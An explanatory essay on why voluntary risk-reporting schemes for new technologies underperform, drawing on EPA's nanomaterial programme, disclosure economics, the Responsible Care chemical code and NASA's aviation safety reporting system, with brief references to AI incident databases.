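# Why voluntary risk reporting schemes for emerging technologies tend to underperform

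## What voluntary risk reporting is and how its results are measured

In a voluntary reporting scheme, a government or other body asks for information about risks that no law obliges anyone to give. Governments often use one when a technology is new, because companies are already selling products, officials know little about the harm those products could do, and a binding rule would take years. In January 2008, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to report on nanomaterials, materials engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The agency wanted to learn quickly what was already on the market, according to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Aviation authorities, hospitals and, more recently, groups that track failures of AI systems also run voluntary schemes.

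The usual complaint about voluntary schemes aimed at companies is that few companies report, and that their reports contain little hazard data, which is evidence about the harm something can do rather than facts about how it is made, used or handled. Governments can instead require companies to report, for example by making them file a pre-market notice before they may make or sell a product.

Many schemes are mandatory for some participants and voluntary for others. In the United States, drug manufacturers must report suspected side effects to the federal drug regulator, while physicians and consumers may choose whether to do so, according to the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report on medical error. In England, National Health Service (NHS) organisations must report patient safety incidents to a national database, but the NHS only encourages individual staff to do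 so.

### Four kinds of scheme

Schemes differ most in what they ask for, and that largely settles who is able to answer.

In an inventory scheme, regulators ask companies which products exist, who makes them, in what quantities and for what uses. Only companies know this, and much of it is commercially sensitive, so regulators usually offer to treat some of it as confidential business information, which they agree not to publish.

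In a safety-data scheme, the regulator asks companies for hazard data and for measurements of how much of a substance reaches workers, consumers or the environment. Companies may not have these data, and producing them costs money. One programme can combine this request with an inventory. A working group of the National Pollution Prevention and Toxics Advisory Committee, which advised EPA, drafted a plan with two tiers (NPPTAC, 2005). In the basic tier, a company would report what it already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and exposure, and about its own precautions. In the in-depth tier, volunteers would generate new hazard data on fewer materials.

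Incident schemes collect reports of incidents, which are events that caused harm or a breach of safety, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The reporter may be a company or hospital, but may also be a pilot, a nurse or a member of the public. Some specialists define near misses more narrowly. Wald and Shojania, in *Incident Reporting*, a chapter of a US government review of patient safety, reserve the term for an error that somebody caught, such as a penicillin order stopped before it reached an allergic patient. If the patient received a similar drug and happened not to react, they call it a "no harm event".

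In the remaining kind of voluntary reporting, a company publishes a document about the safety of its products for anyone to read. Companies that build frontier models, the AI models among the most capable at the time of their release, publish safety policies and test results this way. The company has no form to fill in and chooses what to include, and no official receives the document or sends it back if it is incomplete.

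A company that reports a hazard links it to its own product, and its lawyers and competitors will notice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings outside the firm. An individual has no product to protect but may fear blame, discipline or the loss of a licence, and must find time to write the report. A promise of confidentiality therefore protects companies and individuals from different things. The Institute of Medicine saw an advantage in both sources, because a report from an organisation signals some commitment to fixing the problem, while individuals on the front line can describe what happened there.

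Sometimes the reporter has no stake in what is reported. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public databases of AI incidents and found that both accept reports from anyone and offer no incentive to report. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes this separately as "citizen reporting" because the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

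### Uptake and coverage

Most of the figures that matter about a scheme are fractions, and the scheme supplies only the numerator, so the denominator has to come from another source.

Uptake is the share of those invited or eligible who report at all. Suppose an agency writes to 200 companies about a new class of chemical and 60 of them report, so uptake is 30%. Of those 60, 30 include some hazard data, but only 10 of those send data that a risk assessor can use. The other 20 might send a summary that omits the test method, or results for a different form of the chemical.

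| Stage | Companies | Share of the 200 invited | Share of the 60 that reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported anything | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Included hazard data | 30 | 15% | 50% |
| Sent usable hazard data | 10 | 5% | 17% |

The agency could truthfully announce that uptake was 30%, or that half of its reports contained hazard data, even though it had usable data from only 5% of the companies it asked. The losses at each stage may also have different causes. The 140 companies that never replied might have been unwilling or might not have read the letter, while the 30 that reported without hazard data might not have had any.

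Even the figure of 200 is uncertain, because it counts only the companies on the agency's mailing list, and the agency can't tell from the reports how many others make the chemical. If there are another 200, uptake among eligible companies is 15%, and the share with usable data is 2.5%.

Coverage is the share of the products, materials or events of interest that appear in the reports. It can be well below uptake, because a company can take part without reporting everything it makes. The NPPTAC draft explicitly allowed participants to volunteer only some of their materials. If each of the 200 companies makes five products and the 60 that report list two each, the reports cover 120 of 1,000 products, or 12%. Coverage can also exceed uptake if the companies that report make more products than the others.

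EPA knew of no comprehensive database of nanomaterials to use as a denominator, so its staff assembled a baseline from a catalogue run by the company Nanowerk and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Neither list suited this purpose well, because Nanowerk's did not separate research samples from commercial goods and the Wilson Center's relied on manufacturers' own claims that a product contained nanomaterials.

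EPA therefore had to pick cut-offs. It treated a chemical as commercially relevant if Nanowerk listed five commercial forms of it, or if one product in the Wilson Center's inventory seemed to contain it. Including the scheme's own submissions, staff counted 234 chemicals that were already on the US chemicals register and being produced at the nanoscale. Of these, 91 counted as commercially relevant, and submissions included fewer than a third of those 91. Any coverage figure depends heavily on which total is the denominator, and EPA offered its cut-off of five as a starting point for discussion.

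### Capture rate

For incidents, the corresponding measure is the capture rate, which is the share of events found by an independent check that had also been reported. If auditors find 50 medication errors in a hospital's records and staff had reported 10 of them, the capture rate is 20%. Wald and Shojania cite an American College of Surgeons estimate that incident reports generally capture 5% to 30% of adverse events (harm caused by treatment), so 20% would not be unusually low.

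Public health officials call the same idea "sensitivity". In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines it as A/(A+C), where A is the number of true cases the system detected and C is the number it missed. C is hard to measure because a surveillance system has no record of the cases it missed, so CDC tells evaluators to look for data outside the system, such as medical records or disease registries.

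Audits miss errors too. Capture-recapture, one remedy that CDC mentions, uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate the total. Suppose the hospital received 40 reports of medication errors over the period that the auditors examined. If one error in five is reported, as the audit suggests, then the true number of errors is about 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200, and the auditors found only a quarter of them. This method works only if an error's chance of turning up in the audit is unrelated to its chance of being reported. Often the two are related, because conspicuous errors tend to land on both lists, which makes the capture rate look better than it is. Errors on one list can also be less likely to appear on the other. In one hospital study that Wald and Shojania reviewed, interviews with physicians and the ordinary reporting system together turned up 168 events, only one of which appeared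 in both.

Near misses are even harder to count because many leave no trace for an auditor to find. Wald and Shojania cite estimates that near misses and no-harm events are 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events. That range is too wide to determine what share of these events a scheme receives.

The total number of events that a scheme could capture also depends on how an incident is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an AI incident now in use. The European Union's AI Act mainly limits "serious incident" to harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. The same scheme could capture most events under the narrower definition but very few under the broader one.

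Published documents allow a similar check. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) took AI incidents from public databases and checked whether the companies involved had disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those filings are compulsory, but the method would also work on voluntary documents. The test is lenient because a company passes by naming the right type of risk, even if its description would not have prepared anyone for the incident. The databases also miss some incidents because they depend on media coverage.

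### Data quality

Data quality is whether a report is complete, accurate and specific enough to assess a risk. Of these, completeness is the easiest to measure and the only one a scheme can largely measure itself, by counting blank fields. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, did this for the English NHS database. They found that 99% of reports gave the degree of harm, 63% gave the patient's age, and only 16% gave the type of staff member reporting.

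A completed field in a report can still be wrong. CDC notes that testing accuracy requires comparing a sample of entries with the true values, perhaps by going back to the patients. Specificity has to be checked against a different outside standard, a list of what a risk assessor would need to know. A report might give a material's name, tonnage and uses correctly but reveal nothing about its toxicity.

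### Why more reports may not mean more danger

Without denominators, people fall back on counting reports, and the count is easy to misread. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely an event is to be noticed and reported. Roughly,

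reports = harm per unit of use × amount of use × chance that an event leads to a report.

Suppose a hospital has 100 medication errors in one year and staff report 10% of them. The next year, managers promise not to punish anyone who reports. Errors fall to 80 and staff report 40% of them. The number of reports rises from 10 to 32 even though the hospital has become safer.

Acute NHS hospitals filed 66,931 incident reports between 2003 and 2005, when the reporting system was still spreading, and the database received 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. Howell and colleagues attribute the growth to political emphasis on safety and the willingness of staff to report. It is implausible that English hospitals became many times more dangerous in a decade. Differences between hospitals also suggest that report counts partly reflect willingness to report. Reporting rates in 2011 had no significant association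 with mortality, but they were higher where staff said that their hospital encouraged reporting and kept reports confidential, and lower where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents. These correlations are weak (the strongest is 0.26), so culture explains only a little of the variation. Even so, they make a league table of report counts a poor guide to safety, and Howell and colleagues advise against using one.

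AI incident counts have the same problem, and there is less to correct it with. The AI Incident Database grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 1,200 in October 2025, gaining nearly as many in seventeen months as in all the time before. AI may have become more harmful, people may have used it more, or journalists may have written about it more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the database could also miss more incidents as AI becomes routine, because individual failures may attract less coverage.

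CDC observes that a scheme with a low capture rate can still show a trend if the rate stays reasonably constant. The rate is least likely to stay constant in new schemes, because their organisers are trying to persuade more people to report.

### The yardsticks of 2005

In November 2005, NPPTAC sent EPA criteria for judging a future voluntary nanomaterial scheme. Success would depend on the participation rate, the amount and quality of the information participants generated, and the adequacy of existing precautions. It would also depend on what EPA could learn, including which properties of nanomaterials matter for assessing risk and whether the regulations needed to change.

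The list is sensible, but it has no separate item for coverage. The working group's September draft expected the evaluation to rely largely on participants' submissions, supplemented by interviews. Submissions can supply the numerator of each fraction but not the denominator. The list also had no target figures, so EPA could call its interim results a success in 2009 while acknowledging that many of the gaps in safety data remained.

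There are three competing explanations for poor results. The first is that companies lose by reporting, because what they disclose can lead to regulation, lawsuits or imitation, while a rival that stays quiet avoids all of these. The second is that schemes are distrusted and poorly designed, and that people will report if they feel safe and can see the point, as pilots do under aviation schemes that shield them from some penalties. The third is that the data do not yet exist, so even a willing company has little to report, and a voluntary scheme is a reasonable first step towards finding out what is missing.

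## The view that companies lose by reporting

Two economists argued in 1981 that keeping quiet about a product's hazards should hurt a company so much that nearly every company would disclose them. Anyone who blames poor reporting on companies' incentives to keep quiet has to explain why this does not happen.

### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie about it. Buyers can infer that an unlabeled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". They can also infer that a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller therefore does best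 by stating the true number.

In a simple model, companies' products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest. Every company knows its score and can prove it for free. Outsiders, such as customers or a regulator, assume a silent company has the average score of all silent companies. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining companies average 25, so those between 25 and 50 now publish too. The average keeps halving until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

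In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result by modelling an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, that chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best by withholding nothing. If markets for new technologies worked this way, a regulator could rely on voluntary reports and assume that any company that did not report had a dangerous product.

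Both results require that outsiders can easily check a company's claims and know that the company has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer cannot for later work. He did examine buyers who can absorb only some of the data. The salesman shows them the most favourable items, and they never see the bad results, though they are not exactly fooled because they assume that the items he leaves out are no better.

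### When outsiders cannot tell who knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that investors cannot be sure whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose only half of the companies in the example know their safety scores, and outsiders cannot tell which half. Out of 100 companies, the 50 that do not know their scores stay silent, and their average score is 50. If outsiders assume that silent companies score 50 on average, the 25 companies that know they score below 50 will also stay silent. Those 25 average 25, which lowers the average of the 75 silent companies to 41.7. A company that knows it scores 45 now does better by publishing. As companies like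 this publish, the average of the silent companies falls slightly further and then settles.

It settles at the score t where a company gains nothing by switching between publishing and silence, so t must equal the average of the silent companies. These consist of 50 companies that average 50 and t/2 companies that know their scores and average t/2:

t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (50 + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives t = 41.4. Companies that know their score stay silent if it is below 41.4 and publish it otherwise.

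If nine in ten companies know their scores, only 10 do not, and 0.9t know their scores but keep quiet:

t = (10 × 50 + 0.9t × t/2) ÷ (10 + 0.9t)

This becomes 0.45t² + 10t − 500 = 0, so t = 24.0. In general, if s is the square root of the share of companies that do not know their scores, the cut-off is 100 × s/(1 + s).

| Share that know their score | Cut-off | Publish (of 100) | Know but stay silent | Do not know |
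| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 48.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 90 |
| 50% | 41.4 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 50 |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68.4 | 21.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1 |

About as many companies hide a score when nine in ten know theirs as when half do, so more knowledge does not steadily reduce hiding. The companies hiding a score make up two-thirds of the silent group when nine in ten know theirs, compared with under a third when half do. When only one company in ten knows its score, hardly any hide it, and most companies have nothing to report. In this model, therefore, most silence about a very new technology comes from ignorance, as in the third explanation.

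Companies can also abruptly end their silence when investors learn bad news from another source. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to such cases. Suppose that half of the companies know their scores, and an accident leads outsiders to lower their estimate of a silent company's score from 41.4 to 30. A company that has been withholding a score of 35 now gains by publishing it. If it publishes the evidence immediately, outsiders can infer that it had the evidence all along.

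### Trade secrets, lawsuits, regulators and rivals

Suppose publishing is no longer free and costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. Even if every company knows its score, those below 20 stay silent, because a company at 20 would be left with 10 after the cost, the same as the average score of the companies below it. If only half know their scores, the cost raises the cut-off from 41.4 to 51.8, so more than half of the companies that know their scores stay silent.

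One such cost is the loss of trade secrets. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) used this kind of cost to explain why managers disclose selectively. To assess a new material, for example, a regulator may need to know its coating or how the company makes it, which competitors would also like to know. A regulator can promise to protect confidential business information, but the company has to trust that promise.

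A report also creates a dated record that the company knew about a hazard. If the product later injures someone, the victim's lawyers can ask why the company kept selling it. Silence carries legal risks too. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which failure to disclose was an issue. Both risks are greatest for hazards that a company has found, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not look for hazards at all.

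Liability can remove a company's reason to hide risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that customers who expect full compensation do not care how risky a product is, so the company gains nothing by hiding the risk. If customers can reduce the harm by using the product carefully, the company even wants to warn them. But victims must be able to show which product hurt them, and the company must be able to pay. Both are doubtful when a new substance causes slow or widespread harm.

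Reporting can also attract a regulator's attention. An agency that learns of a hazard may restrict the product or ask for more tests, and it will start with the companies that reported. A rival that doesn't report can keep selling the same material for longer.

Rivals can share the benefits of reporting without sharing the cost. Suppose ten companies make the same material, and a $1 million safety study would save each of them $300,000 by preventing an unnecessary restriction. The study is worth $3 million to the industry, but a company that pays for it alone loses $700,000 while the other nine gain. If one company were large enough to receive 40% of the total benefit, or $1.2 million, it would pay for the study even if no other company contributed. The economist Mancur Olson made this general argument about collective action in 1965. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave the problem out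 of their model by assuming that each company makes a different product.

Firms in an industry share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the consequences often fall on the whole industry rather than on the firms responsible. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of trade associations, observes that firms can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining it.

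### Responsible Care and companies that join for cover

These arguments explain why companies might stay out of a voluntary programme, but some may join one because membership makes them look better than they are. The best-known evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

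Responsible Care was a code of conduct rather than a scheme for reporting risks to a government, so it tests the incentive view only indirectly. Members adopted six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to their trade association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. When King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements.

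King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 companies, which owned 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which larger plants must report, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and counted a company as dirty if its plants emitted more. This avoided counting companies as dirty merely because they were large or made products that are dirty to produce.

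In 1990, members tended to be larger and better known than other companies. After allowing for those differences, King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members. The tendency was modest. From 1990 to 1996, the correlation between membership and relative emissions was 0.08, compared with 0.30 between membership and company size.

The 1990 result is also weak evidence that companies joined for cover, because many companies already belonged to the association when it made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They too were dirtier than non-members, but the estimated effect was about half as large (0.128 against 0.237 in the statistical model). Companies that left in those years were also dirtier than non-members, which is hard to explain if dirty companies valued the cover.

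Membership did not seem to make companies cleaner. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. This gap remained when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Non-members also improved faster relative to their peers, but that difference was no longer statistically significant with the same control.

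King and Lenox suggest that the programme could act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. This resembles Dye's argument about silence, except that a weak company hides among members rather than among companies that have no information. The smoke screen works only if outsiders cannot judge each member separately. But a dirty company might also join because it has the most to learn from others. King and Lenox also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

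Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins it. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. For companies with several plants, they predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Local pressure on a New Jersey plant, for example, might make its owner more likely to join without directly changing emissions at the owner's Louisiana plant. They found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%.

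They also criticise the earlier study's data. King and Lenox had estimated changes in plant size partly from a production figure that plants reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The later paper used separate employment data and also found no benefit, which makes the earlier result more credible.

The programme may have done more to improve safety than to reduce pollution. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and draws public attention, while slow emissions are easier for a company to overlook. If so, voluntary programmes may work better for risks that a company already has reason to control.

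Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about voluntary pollution programmes, in which some researchers find them quite effective and others find them useless or even harmful. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care required every member to obtain independent certification from 2005. The pollution findings therefore apply to the programme before it had outside checks. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's body for operating safety, which twice gave its own assessments to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

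### Whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing

Polinsky and Shavell's main objection to making companies disclose what they know is that companies may then choose to know less. In their model, a company decides whether to pay for a test that reveals how much harm its product does. A voluntary rule lets it publish a good result and hide a bad one. The test is less valuable to the company under a compulsory rule, because it must publish the result either way.

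One of their examples shows how this can leave society worse off. Ignoring harm, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The product costs nothing to make, and its harm to each buyer is either 4, with a 25% chance, or 6. Testing costs half of the companies 0.2 and the other half 1.

Without a test, customers expect harm of 5.5. Only those who value the product at 7 will buy it, at a price of 1.5, so the company earns 0.15 per potential customer. If a test finds harm of 4, the company can sell to everyone at a price of 1 and earn 1. If it finds harm of 6 and the company must disclose it, the company earns only 0.1. Its average profit with a test is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. The test is therefore worth 0.325 − 0.15 = 0.175, which is less than even the cheapest test costs, so nobody tests.

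If disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad result can stay silent, and customers can't tell it from one that never tested. Customers take this into account, so a silent company's profit falls slightly, to 0.129. But a company that tests now earns 0.346 on average before the cost of the test, so testing is worth about 0.218. Companies that can test for 0.2 therefore do so, and more customers buy the products that turn out to be safer.

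Polinsky and Shavell also give an example in which the compulsory rule is better. The only change is that the chance of the lower harm is 80%. The cheaper test is then worth buying under either rule, so the only effect of a voluntary rule is to let companies hide bad results.

| | 25% chance of lower harm | 80% chance of lower harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a test if disclosure is compulsory | 0.175 | 0.22 |
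| Value of a test if disclosure is voluntary | 0.218 | 0.53 |
| Social benefit if disclosure is compulsory | 0.150 | 0.79 |
| Social benefit if disclosure is voluntary | 0.163 | 0.70 |

Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when each system is better. Their argument also gives little support to voluntary schemes as a source of hazard data. In the first example, three-quarters of the tests show the greater harm, and companies publish none of those results. The social gain comes entirely from additional favourable results. The model also includes only harm to buyers, who can refuse to buy, and leaves out harm to workers and neighbours.

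Polinsky and Shavell therefore accept that companies hide bad news, and their argument is mainly against requiring disclosure without also requiring tests. They agree that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly regulate testing as well, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. This problem is likely to be worse for a new technology, because regulators may not yet know which tests matter.

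### What would count against the incentive view

The incentive view can be made to fit almost any result. Its supporters can say that companies have something to lose when few report, and that they want protection when many do. Low uptake, as in the nanomaterial schemes, does not show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it. Supporters of the incentive view need to predict in advance which companies will report, and to which schemes.

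If companies are hiding bad results, those that report hazard data should have safer products than those that do not. In the example where half of the companies know their scores, those that publish average 70.7 and the silent ones average 41.4. If independent tests found no such difference, hiding bad results could not be the main reason for silence, although trade secrets or free-riding still could be. If free-riding is the reason, a company that alone makes a material should be more willing to study it than one of ten makers, because it keeps all of the benefit.

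Regulators could also require companies that did not report to hand over any studies they hold, as some compulsory schemes do. If the companies had none, that would be evidence that they were not concealing results. Incentives could still be part of the explanation, because a company might have avoided testing so that it would have nothing to disclose. If companies avoided testing because they feared lawsuits, they should test more once the law protects those that report what they find.

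Another way to test this view is to change a scheme without changing what companies could lose by reporting. An agency could send half of the eligible companies a clearer form and tell them how it had used earlier reports, while keeping the liability and confidentiality rules the same for everyone. If many more of those companies then sent hazard data, including unfavourable results, the losses from reporting could not have been the main obstacle. A promise of immunity would be a less useful test because it changes both what a company can lose and how much it trusts the agency.

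## The view that distrust and poor design are to blame

If poor design discourages reporting, a better-designed scheme should attract more reports even when people have as much to lose as before. Something close to this happened in American aviation. In 1975 the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a voluntary scheme that pilots distrusted. A year later it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

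People who favour the design explanation take ASRS as evidence that most people who work with a dangerous technology want it to be safer, and will report even their own mistakes if doing so is safe, easy and visibly useful. They think that if a scheme receives few reports, its organisers should ask what put people off before giving up on voluntary reporting.

### The warning that reached only one airline

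On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

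Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots discovered their error after landing and reported it to their company's new internal reporting programme, which warned all United pilots. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that argues for confidential reporting, notes that there was then no way to share the warning with other airlines.

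Fear of punishment played no obvious part in this failure, since the United crew had reported voluntarily and their employer had acted on the report. The accident showed that the industry needed a shared reporting scheme but left open who should run it.

### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA began its own scheme in May 1975, promising not to use reports against the people who sent them. It also waived disciplinary action for anyone who reported promptly, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Reynard, who directed ASRS, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. Reynard adds that incident schemes dating back to the early 1940s had disappointed for much the same reason.

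The FAA therefore asked NASA to redesign the scheme, receive and analyse the reports, and remove the names. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early progress report. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins.

This change is good evidence for the design view because the FAA offered to waive penalties both before and after it. The formal risk to pilots of reporting was about the same in 1975 as in 1976, and the main difference was who read the report. But Reynard does not say how many reports the FAA's scheme had received, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The FAA's scheme also lasted less than a year and might have won more trust with time.

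### What makes people willing to report

The designers wanted ASRS to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) still cites these four principles. Independence means that reports go to a neutral recipient, a body with no power to punish the reporter. NASA also bars ASRS analysts from working for the FAA or the airlines while they handle reports.

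Reynard separates two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. Under "transactional immunity", the FAA also waives some penalties for the violation itself, even if it learns of the violation from another source. Reynard considers use immunity essential but thinks a scheme could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity.

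The remaining features concern effort and usefulness. The form has boxes for details such as the weather and the type of aircraft, followed by space to describe what happened. NASA estimates that it takes half an hour to complete. Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read the reports, so reporters can expect to be understood. Reynard thought few things were as frustrating as sending a government body the information it had asked for and hearing nothing back. In his time, NASA answered each report with a dated receipt, a letter of thanks, the latest safety newsletter and two blank forms.

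NASA also gives much of the credit to an advisory committee drawn from across the industry. Its members helped design the scheme and then recommended it to their unions and associations, so a pilot who doubted a government promise could hear about the scheme from a colleague.

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, set out the best-known theory behind this approach in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that people will report their errors only in a "just culture", where they trust their organisation not to punish honest mistakes and know which conduct it will punish. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty because colleagues would think it unfair if reckless people escaped punishment.

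One recommended test for whether to punish a mistake is to ask whether someone else with similar training might have made it in the same circumstances. Many competent pilots could misread a badly drawn chart, so punishing one who did would do little for safety. A pilot who flew drunk would fail the test. Somebody still has to decide the cases in between, and a just culture depends on people trusting those decisions too.

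### How NASA handles a report

Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, describes a crew who found that an arrival chart gave an altitude as 2,000 feet when it should have been 3,000. They had to reprogram the flight computer while descending into an unfamiliar airport. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a report like theirs goes through the following steps:

1. The pilot submits the form online or by post. The pilot's name and contact details go on a separate section called the identification strip.
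2. NASA records the date, and two analysts read the report within five working days.
3. If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert without any names to an organisation that can deal with it. In this case that was the chart's publisher.
4. An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask for details. This has to happen before NASA removes the strip, because NASA keeps no other record of who sent the report.
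5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and removes anything else that could identify the people or companies involved. It combines reports from different people about the same event.
6. Analysts classify the event, check the entry and add it to a public database. NASA then destroys the original report.

The publisher replied that it had missed the altitude when it revised the chart. It had already issued a correction notice and would replace the chart within two weeks.

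NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert, and some reporters feel that nobody is listening. In *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of NASA's ASRS newsletter, an air traffic controller describes a near collision on the approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey. The controller begs for a review of the procedure and writes that colleagues "have been screaming about this for years".

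Expert analysis is also expensive. Processing ASRS reports now costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office (2025). Linda Connell, a former ASRS director, told the news organisation InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them. Funding had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports had risen sharply.

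### What the immunity covers

A federal rule forbids the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except when they concern accidents or crimes. The scheme does not cover these, and if someone reports one anyway, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

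- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The returned identification strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The finding of a violation stays on the record, so the pilot cannot rely on the waiver again for five years. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so employers can still discipline the pilot and other people can still sue.

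The scheme's protection for people who report is narrower than some descriptions suggest. For example, Connell told General Aviation News (2012) that for pilots who report in time, "There will not be any disciplinary action." She also said that asking people to be open and then prosecuting them would have doomed the scheme from the start.

The FAA tightened its original waiver in July 1979 after a period of controversy. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the scheme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and thousands a month in later decades, so the narrower waiver did not stop it from growing.

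### Who reports now

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 11,992 reports in June 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 48% of them, flight attendants 17%, and general aviation pilots, who include private flyers, 16%. NASA issued 35 alerts that month, or about one for every 340 reports.

Most of these reports reach NASA through airlines. In its statement to the budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85%) of them. Airline employees typically fill in their company's form, and the airline passes on selected parts electronically. Many airlines have agreed with the FAA and the pilots' union that pilots who report this way also receive limited immunity.

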